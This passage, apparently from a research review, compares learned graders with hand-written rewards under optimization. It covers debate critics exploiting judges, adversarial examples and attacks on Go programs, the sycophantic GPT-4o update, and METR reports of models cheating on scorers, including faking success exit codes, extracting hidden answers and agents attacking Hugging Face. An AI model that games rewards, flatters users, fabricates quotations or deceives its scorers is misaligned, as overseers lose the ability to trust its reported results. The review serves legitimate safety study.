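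Critics can exploit judges too. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on nearly every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe concurrent work by Wells and others in which debate made the solver more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suggest the difference arose because the model in that study had already largely mastered its easier problems.

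The critic learned to do what it was rewarded for, regardless of its instructions. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely did, and it had learned to complain about ambiguous wording as well as point out skipped steps.

A second round, in which the solver replied to the critique, helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The second round then brought accuracy nearly back to the level that the normal judge had reached with a single critique. But with the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution, and the solver, when it could reply, responded with capital letters and accusations.

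The judge may limit what debate can achieve. In another experiment, the critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Other changes did not make the judge harder to exploit. Having it choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it grade one at a time, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to more severe reward hacking later.

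### A judge inside an exact formula

Arunkumar and colleagues' comparison has the most precise measure of true value, because a program computes exactly which features caused each decision that their models explain. Models trained on a hand-written proxy that did not penalize irrelevant features learned to pad their lists with them. A run with a language-model judge ended with a true reward of 0.865, almost equal to the 0.871 average for runs trained on the exact reward.

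The judge, a small Claude model, replaced only the first of two scoring steps, which extracts the list of features that an explanation names. The second step still used an exact formula to calculate precision and recall from that list, and this formula determined which features mattered and penalized padding. The judge therefore never had to apply an open concept such as "a good explanation". The result, from a single run, shows that a model can extract the inputs for a sound written formula without undermining it, but does not show that the judge was a better grader than the rule.

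Arunkumar and colleagues damaged the exact reward in several ways and trained a model against each version. The other written proxies in the experiment failed in different ways, and some did not fail at all.

| Reward used in training | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact reward, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Exact formula with a judge listing the features | 0.865 |
| Formula based on an outdated decision rule, two runs | 0.875 and 0.840 |
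| Random errors in 5% of feature readings | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 30% of feature readings | 0.641 |
| Credit only for stating the right decision | 0.714 |
| Credit if the named features determine the decision, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The outdated rule did no measurable harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly, even where it gave them the wrong score. Another proxy gave credit only for the right decision. Nearly every response got full marks, so subtracting the group average left no signal in 137 of 150 training steps. The model did not exploit this proxy, but it also learned almost nothing from it.

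Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the harm before training by measuring selection error, the probability that a proxy prefers the worse of two explanations. For all the damaged rewards, they fitted the formula

loss of true reward ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produce a signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for proxies that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. The judge had a selection error of 0.090, scored slightly too low on average, and produced a signal in 83% of steps. The formula therefore predicts a loss of about 0.06, while the observed loss was 0.006.

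The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. In ten replications with different software or models, the padding proxy always did some damage, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. As before, proxies that scored too high did more harm for the same amount of misranking, although the size of the difference was uncertain. The replications did not include the run with the judge.

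Padding also carried over to new material. A model trained on the padding proxy still named nearly every feature when it explained decisions from real software policies it had never seen. Language-model judges are therefore not the only objectives open to an exploit that works everywhere.

### How well one account fits

One simple explanation of these results is that written rules hold up when they capture nearly the whole goal, and learned graders hold up longer when the available rule captures little of it. This fits the results on Reddit summaries and competition mathematics well. ROUGE captures little of what makes a summary good, and it did worse than reward models. Matching an answer key captures almost everything that Kenton and colleagues measured, and it did better than the judge.

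The results on the science questions fit this account badly. The program recognized only 47% of correct answers, so a learned verifier should have done better. Adding general-verifier did raise accuracy, from 41.4% with the program alone to 45.0%, but adding R1-Distill-Verifier lowered it to 35.9%, slightly below the model's 36.4% before training.

The type of error explains this better than the number of errors. The program rejected many correct answers but accepted almost no wrong ones, so a model could raise its score only by giving correct answers in a form the program recognized. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted some answers with no content, which were easy to produce. ROUGE and the padding proxy also rewarded bad responses that the model could produce.

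False negatives can still do serious harm. Yue and Vance found that a judge's mistaken rejections taught a model to refuse a whole category of questions it could answer. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and others on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. Random false positives may be relatively harmless because a model cannot learn to produce them on purpose. In the experiment with the exact formula, random errors in 30% of feature readings harmed the model about as much as the padding proxy did, even though the noisy scores were too low on average.

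A proxy's average closeness to the true reward is also a poor guide to whether it will withstand optimization. A proxy that counted only recall differed from the true reward by an average of 0.09 across the test explanations, compared with 0.24 for the padding proxy, yet the models padded their answers under both. A rule can therefore capture most of a goal and still fail if the missing part is easy to exploit.

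The graders also had different information, which the simple account leaves out. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the program had the correct answer and the judge did not. In the hybrid experiments by Huang and colleagues, both graders had it, and the learned verifiers ranged from better than the program alone to much worse. Some of the apparent advantage of written rules in mathematics therefore comes from having an answer key. ROUGE also used a reference, a human summary, but a text can have many good summaries, so matching one is a much weaker test than matching the answer to a mathematics problem.

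Most of the learned graders that withstood optimization also worked within hand-written limits. The reward models scored summaries of at most 48 tokens, the answer verifiers compared responses with a key, the debate critics had a word limit, and the judge of explanations supplied a list to an exact formula. The researchers observed training without the limit only for debate, where the critic soon exploited the judge.

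## Adversarial examples against learned classifiers

A search that edits a grader's input directly can reach inputs that a model trained against the grader might never write. Researchers have studied this kind of search most closely on image classifiers, networks trained on labelled pictures to recognize things such as dogs, cars or handwritten digits. Like helpfulness, "dog" is an open concept, but a person can usually tell at a glance whether a classifier has applied it correctly.

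### How many tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it, and always found a change that people could hardly see. They made AlexNet, then a leading classifier, label photographs of other things as ostriches by changing the pixels by less than 1% of the brightness range on average.

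Random changes to an image do far less damage than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as large made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Misclassified images are therefore rare even close to an ordinary image, and only a search finds them reliably.

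Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that someone changes each of n pixels by ε, always in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

ε · m · n.

For example, suppose a classifier gives each of an image's 10,000 pixels a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and the image scores 3 for "cat", which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 95%. Moving every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, to −7, and the probability of "cat" falls below 0.1%. If the same changes had random signs, most would cancel and the score would typically move by only 0.1. For a fixed change per pixel, the total effect of the coordinated changes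 grows with the number of pixels.

For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. If J(x, y) is the network's error on image x with correct label y, the attack is a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the error, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, up or down. This step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A later method, projected gradient descent, repeats smaller steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that rarely occur.

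The linear account of adversarial examples is probably incomplete for deep networks. It predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions and that the network's response bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

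### High scores for unrecognizable images

An attack that starts with a photograph of a dog produces an image that still looks like a dog. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched for whatever image a classifier would label with the most confidence, regardless of what it looked like. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones that score highest. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images of static that the network labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

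A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes withstood this search better. After 20,000 rounds of changes to individual pixels, its median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, and median confidence reached 88.11% in a quarter as many rounds. A grader that seems robust against one kind of search can therefore fail against another with the same goal.

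Many of these images contained features typical of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Repeating such a feature often raised the classifier's confidence further. The classifier had learned features that distinguish a baseball from the 999 other classes, but those features aren't enough to make something a baseball.

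These images are a close experimental counterpart to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces, since a person would reject most of them immediately. The search also produced a few of the recognizable pictures Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for, and a selective art competition accepted some of the team's entries.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" also tested whether adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class would solve the problem. The network was retrained and the search repeated. On digits, this did not help even after 15 rounds. On photographs, one round reduced the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 pictures that people had evolved to look like real objects in the new class. It had partly learned to recognize the drawing method instead of the objects depicted.

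Combining several classifiers gave limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks, and the search still found images that received an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers fail in this way because they have learned real patterns in their data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image.

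Suppose a measure of furriness averages 1 in the correct direction and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. In the worst case it still averages 0.9, so it is robust. A faint texture might average 0.5 in the correct direction, but if an attacker can shift it by 2, its worst-case average is −1.5. Ordinary training rewards using both features because both help predict the label.

To show that such fragile features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label. They then trained a new network only on the altered photographs, with those wrong labels. To people, every photograph looked mislabelled. In one version, the wrong label depended on the original class, so every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that learned visible shapes from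 these photographs would have called every real cat a dog. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features.

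Critics disputed how much of this followed from the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the small alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. For the randomly labelled photographs, a linear model that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy, so leakage explained at least part of the result. In the version with systematic wrong labels, the same kind of model reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so that version remains good evidence.

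In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a different kind of adversarial example by searching for changes that fooled one network but not ten others. The search succeeded 98.6% of the time, and a newly trained network made the same mistake on only 0.8% of the examples, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on these examples learned nothing useful about real photographs, scoring 2.5%. The examples exploited accidents in one network's parameters instead of patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

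Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed fragile features cause every adversarial example. Fixing all the bugs would still leave those fragile features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they also accept that the data may contain a useful fragile feature that some kinds of network don't learn.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features are useful beyond the method that found them. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They measured how much of the accuracy obtained from natural images remained. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of it under every method, while fragile features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues call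 fragile features shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This weakens the claim that they carry real information about the objects, but a reward model also learns from labels, so it might take the same shortcuts.

Fragile features may also have more in common with human perception than they seem to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that images that fool networks can also fool people who see them only briefly.

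### What this means for a learned concept of value

The experiment with systematic wrong labels supports one of Yudkowsky's premises. The labels fitted both a concept based on visible shapes and one based on faint patterns, and the network relied heavily on the faint patterns, which no person would have chosen. A grader trained on approval could likewise learn anything that predicts approval in its data. Some of these features are visible, such as the lists and long answers that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Others might be patterns of wording that a reviewer would not notice even when reading a highly rated response.

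*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, describes this as training that is "too smart" rather than "too dumb". The difference affects the remedy. An ensemble of separately trained graders should catch many errors that are accidents of one network's parameters, but its members may share errors that come from patterns in the data. More data of the same kind would not remove them, because the patterns would predict approval there too. Grace's expectation that more data brings learned values closer to human ones is therefore more likely to hold for accidental errors than for predictive shortcuts. To remove a shortcut, the designers need examples in which it and the true objective give different results.

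### Training on the search's own results

Adversarial training supplies the missing examples. In each round, an attack looks for the most damaging small change to every training image, and the network learns to give the altered image its original label. Training minimizes the average of

max J(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ within the allowed limit,

where ordinary training would minimize J(x, y).

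Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial digits generated by their one-step attack, which cut its error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another. Training can repair weak points only after the search has found them. The improved network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

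Adversarial training also changes what a classifier's highest-scoring images look like. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used gradient steps to raise the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier, which produced realistic images of the class. The same classifier could generate new images and edit existing ones, although it was trained only to classify. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the same procedure produces imperceptible and meaningless changes when applied to an ordinary classifier.

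Adversarially trained classifiers provide the best evidence from images for the optimistic side of the dispute. Grace's critics had predicted that the face a classifier scores highest would not look human. They appear to be right about ordinary classifiers, but optimizing an image for an adversarially trained classifier's score can produce one that a person would accept. However, realistic results from one search method do not rule out that another method would find worse images with even higher scores.

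Adversarial training also depends on people writing a rule for which changes to an input should not affect its label. For images, the rule usually limits how much each pixel's value may change. This works because nearly everyone agrees that a slightly altered photo of a dog still shows a dog. No comparably simple rule covers changes to an essay or a plan, since adding the word "not" can reverse its meaning.

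### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences under the same attacks. On its main test, an attacker may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The leaderboard's figures as of April 2026, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
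|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training published in 2018, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Best entry, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.66 |

The best CIFAR-10 entry is only about one percentage point less accurate than the undefended network on unaltered images, misclassifying about 6% of them. It still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images.

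These figures are upper limits, because they count only failures that known attacks have found. *RobustBench*, the paper describing the leaderboard, says that the leaderboard's standard attack combines several methods and that outsiders may submit stronger attacks. One entry scored 75.28% on the standard attack and 73.10% after further attacks designed against its defence. Another entry's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

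People do not score 100% on these images either. The best entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which three people and GPT-4 were shown the 2,629 test images that the attack made the model misclassify. Their average performance was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. The paper counts 727 of the attacked images as invalid tests. Excluding them raises the model's accuracy under attack to about 79%, assuming that all the images it classified correctly were valid.

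In the study, average human accuracy under attack was 90.46%, about 17 points above the model's. This comparison favours people, because the changes were chosen to fool the model, not them. Even so, small changes that leave most people correct often fool the best classifier on the list.

### Scale and generative classifiers

Scale has helped when combined with adversarial training. The best CIFAR-10 entry added 300 million synthetic images to the original training set of 50,000 photographs. The study behind it also fitted a formula to the effects of more training. Under this formula, accuracy levels off at about the level people reached, even with synthetic images as good as real ones. This suggests that more computation and better data could close most of the remaining gap with people, but the formula extrapolates from models well below that level. It also covers only tiny changes to an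 image, which are a small part of what an unrestricted search can do.

There is less evidence that scale helps without adversarial training. The network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static than the digit network, but regular patterns still fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that dog and cat classes, which their data covered most densely, were also harder to imitate. They could not tell whether this was because the network had seen more such images or because an image had to pass as a "Japanese spaniel" without also passing as another spaniel.

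Another proposed defence uses generative models. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, and must assign every possible image, even static, to one of its classes. A generative model also estimates p(x), the probability of the image itself. A system could then treat its label as unreliable whenever p(x) was very low. A KL penalty works on a similar principle.

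Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to large photographs. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the benefit may be limited. They found that classifiers built on the features learned by diffusion models, which are trained to restore noisy images, were still largely vulnerable to strong attacks, even when the training images contained mainly robust features. But those classifiers did not use p(x) to reject unlikely images, so the original proposal remains open. Like other methods that stay close to familiar examples, it would also penalize excellent but unusual responses.

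### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

Exact rules decide who wins in the board game Go, so researchers can measure a failure without another learned grader. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, uses a neural network to judge positions and a search through possible moves to check those judgements. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo. The adversary steers the game toward positions where connected stones form a closed loop, and KataGo misjudges the danger to such groups.

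The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. An expert player on the research team also learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Different programs therefore share the weakness, and a person can exploit it with legal moves, without imperceptible adjustments.

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attack to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers' adversary, after further training, won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from that attack and from another, in which KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two. The researchers trained a third version of the looping attack, which used a larger, elongated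 group. It won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The newer adversaries won less often than the original had against the undefended program, so the training probably narrowed the range of attacks that worked, but it didn't teach KataGo to understand looped groups in general. Retraining on digits had failed in a similar way, because each retrained classifier was still vulnerable to a new variant of the attack.

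These results are strong evidence against Hibbard's defence that accurate recognition would be enough. KataGo judges ordinary positions more accurately than people do, but a person can still beat it with a strategy that targets its errors.

### Every one-word answer to a question

Researchers can also search a reward model directly. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible long responses, but in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code, emoji and blank space. They tested ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all of which ranked highly on a standard benchmark.

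For the smallest model, the highest-scoring tokens were sensible. "LOVE" scored 4.56, and "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "bliss" were close behind. Always choosing the best of 256,000 tokens is a shift of about 12.5 nats from picking one at random, so this is a success for a learned concept, though on a very small space of answers. The figure isn't directly comparable to nats in language-model training, where the shift is measured from a model that already favours plausible words.

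The bottom of the list included words for killers, massacres and rape, as one might expect, with scores around −9.3 or lower. But "pathologist" and a plural noun for Black people scored nearly as low, at −9.25. Christian and colleagues found that references to several identity groups scored systematically too low across the models. They suggest that this came from training for harmlessness. If hateful text often mentioned these groups and labelers rejected it, the mention itself would predict rejection.

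Models trained for similar purposes also ranked the answers very differently and tended to overrate common tokens. A gradient-guided search through longer answers found similar biases. These errors are moderate, but they affect whole categories and can occur on ordinary inputs. A model trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning certain people while all its responses still looked normal.

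### How far the analogy goes

An attack on an image classifier is a stronger search than most training against a grader. The attacker can usually read the gradient and adjust thousands of pixel values separately. Language model training doesn't use the grader's gradient with respect to the words. It uses only the scores of responses the model writes. A KL penalty may keep those responses close to the model's original output, so the model may never write the responses that would expose many of the grader's flaws. The zero in the leaderboard's first row is therefore too pessimistic a forecast for a reward model under ordinary training.

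But a trained system can discover adversarial inputs without adjusting them pixel by pixel. The Go adversaries learned sequences of legal moves, and the models trained by Huang and colleagues learned to answer with an opening brace.

Errors do damage when they give a bad response a high score. If a model writes a good summary and adds an invisible mark that raises its score, the summary is still good. Nguyen and colleagues' unrecognizable images are therefore more relevant to optimization than barely altered photographs, but most robustness figures measure only accuracy on barely altered images. A classifier with 73.71% accuracy under attack has been tested against changes of 3% per colour value, not against every image that an unrestricted search could produce.

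None of these experiments fairly compares learned and hand-coded recognizers. Nobody has written a rule that identifies dogs in photographs nearly as well as a trained network, so there is no rule of similar accuracy to attack. The linear example applies to any weighted sum of thousands of pixels, whether a person or an algorithm chose the weights. Go has an exact rule for who has won, and the adversaries beat the learned judgement without breaking that rule. But the rule scores only finished games, and KataGo needs a learned evaluator because no one has written a comparably good rule for judging unfinished ones.

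## What developers report from training and deployment

AI developers optimize larger models for longer than most of the experiments described so far did, and they use rewards meant for real products. But they usually combine several rewards and change several things at once, so it is often hard to tell whether a rule or a learned grader caused a failure.

### Why DeepSeek used rules to train reasoning

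In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek report training a model, R1-Zero, to reason through reinforcement learning with only hand-coded rewards. One reward depended on whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matched the correct one, or whether its code passed prepared test cases. The other depended on whether the model had marked off its reasoning as instructed. The model wrote about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 training steps, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

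DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The first reason is the company's own observation, and no matching R1-Zero run with a neural reward model supports it. The second would favour rule-based rewards even if both kinds of reward withstood optimization equally well.

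The rules also gave no credit for readable reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. The mixing reflected an omission in the rules more than reward hacking, since the answers did improve. The omission was easy to fix because a program can count the words in a given language.

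For general requests, whose answers no program can check, DeepSeek trained R1 against learned reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order randomized, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. Despite these precautions, DeepSeek found that longer training against learned rewards could lead to reward hacking. It therefore used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

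*DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph as evidence that the model exploited errors in its helpfulness reward model. In the graph, the helpfulness reward rises while performance in programming contests falls. This links the decline to training with the reward model, but doesn't prove that the model was exploiting its errors. The reward model was trained only on questions that did not require reasoning, so programming skill may have declined because the reward did nothing to preserve it. Human ratings of the same responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

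Limited use of the learned rewards seems to have helped. During the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its programming-contest rating also rose, from 1,746 to 2,029, probably because the rule-based rewards for reasoning continued throughout. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval responses, so some of the gain on that benchmark may reflect preferences it shared with DeepSeek's reward model. Still, the experiments on overoptimization support stopping early when a developer has a separate measure of quality.

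### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response, so a model probably predicted these ratings, which would make the signal a learned proxy.

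OpenAI blames the user ratings in combination with other changes in the update, which affected how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If one new signal gets 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.08 points (0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.6). If each gets 15%, the flattering answer wins by 0.04, a problem that testing each signal separately would not have revealed.

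OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the return to more balanced answers does not show which one was responsible. If the primary signal was itself a learned grader, the episode also shows one learned grader restraining another. The episode is better evidence against optimizing immediate approval than against learned graders in general. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

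The failure is more like Yudkowsky's example of human faces wired into smiles than his example of molecular smiley faces, because the ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked in the moment. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, but the company didn't measure flattery in any of the tests it used to decide on the release.

Trials with users didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group and looked at their ratings, their choices between responses and their usage. The users seemed to like it, but these measures were a poor independent check because they resembled the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

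### A reward that favoured goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often, a failure OpenAI traced to a single reward. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

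Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI found one reward signal that scored responses with creature words above otherwise similar responses without them. This comparison is stronger evidence of a link between the reward and the use of creature words than OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update provides for a link between user ratings and flattery. The signal was probably a learned grader that had picked up an accidental preference, since it is unlikely that anyone wrote a rule favouring goblins.

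The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI explains that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples or preference data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company responded by retiring the personality, removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the personality. A grader's error can therefore persist after the grader is removed, because later models learn from text that contains it.

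Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a grader accidentally rewarded a certain way of hedging or reassuring people instead, the problem might go unnoticed for much longer.

### Cheating on written scorers

Reports about hand-written checks come mostly from evaluations, where a program scores the model but does not train it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

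METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. How METR counts these attempts greatly affects its estimate of the model's ability.

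| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

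This is strong evidence that the scorers had gaps, since accepting their scores raises the estimate more than twentyfold. It is weaker evidence about what happens when developers optimize a written objective, because nobody reports training the model on METR's scorers. The tendency to cheat came from earlier training on some other mixture of rewards. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, which fits the controlled experiments on test gaming.

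METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* states that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts at one programming task that METR had made sufficiently hard. Because the 80% figure comes from a single task, it is weak evidence of how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

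80,000 Hours argues that training encourages cheating because it rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. If 80,000 Hours is right, a model could learn to cheat one scorer, such as a language-model judge, and later cheat a different one, such as a test suite.

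Anthropic has studied how models exploit written checks during training. Its researchers gave a model extra training text, 1% of which was invented documents describing exploits that worked in the company's own training environments. One exploit ends a test program early with the exit code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. At first, it exploited the checks less than 1% of the time. The experiment shows that written checks in real use had gaps, but it can't show how often an ordinary model would have found them, because the researchers had told this one about the exploits.

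The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models. This reason points to the training environments as a whole and doesn't single out rules or learned graders.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the benchmark's scorer worked, and less by stealing answers.

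Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. An agent with such a task could pass only by deceiving or interfering with the scorer. The agents also expected the scorer to check how they reached an answer, although OpenAI's version did not.

An open concept alone would not have removed this incentive, because a language-model judge told to accept only successful solutions would also have rejected every honest attempt at an impossible task. The agents could have scored honestly if the objective, whether applied by a rule or a judge, had given credit for correctly reporting that a task could not be solved. In the controlled experiments with contradictory tests, an instruction to stop and report the fault had a similar effect.

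METR inferred the motive from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, but had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings do not identify the reward that led to it.

### What companies disclose

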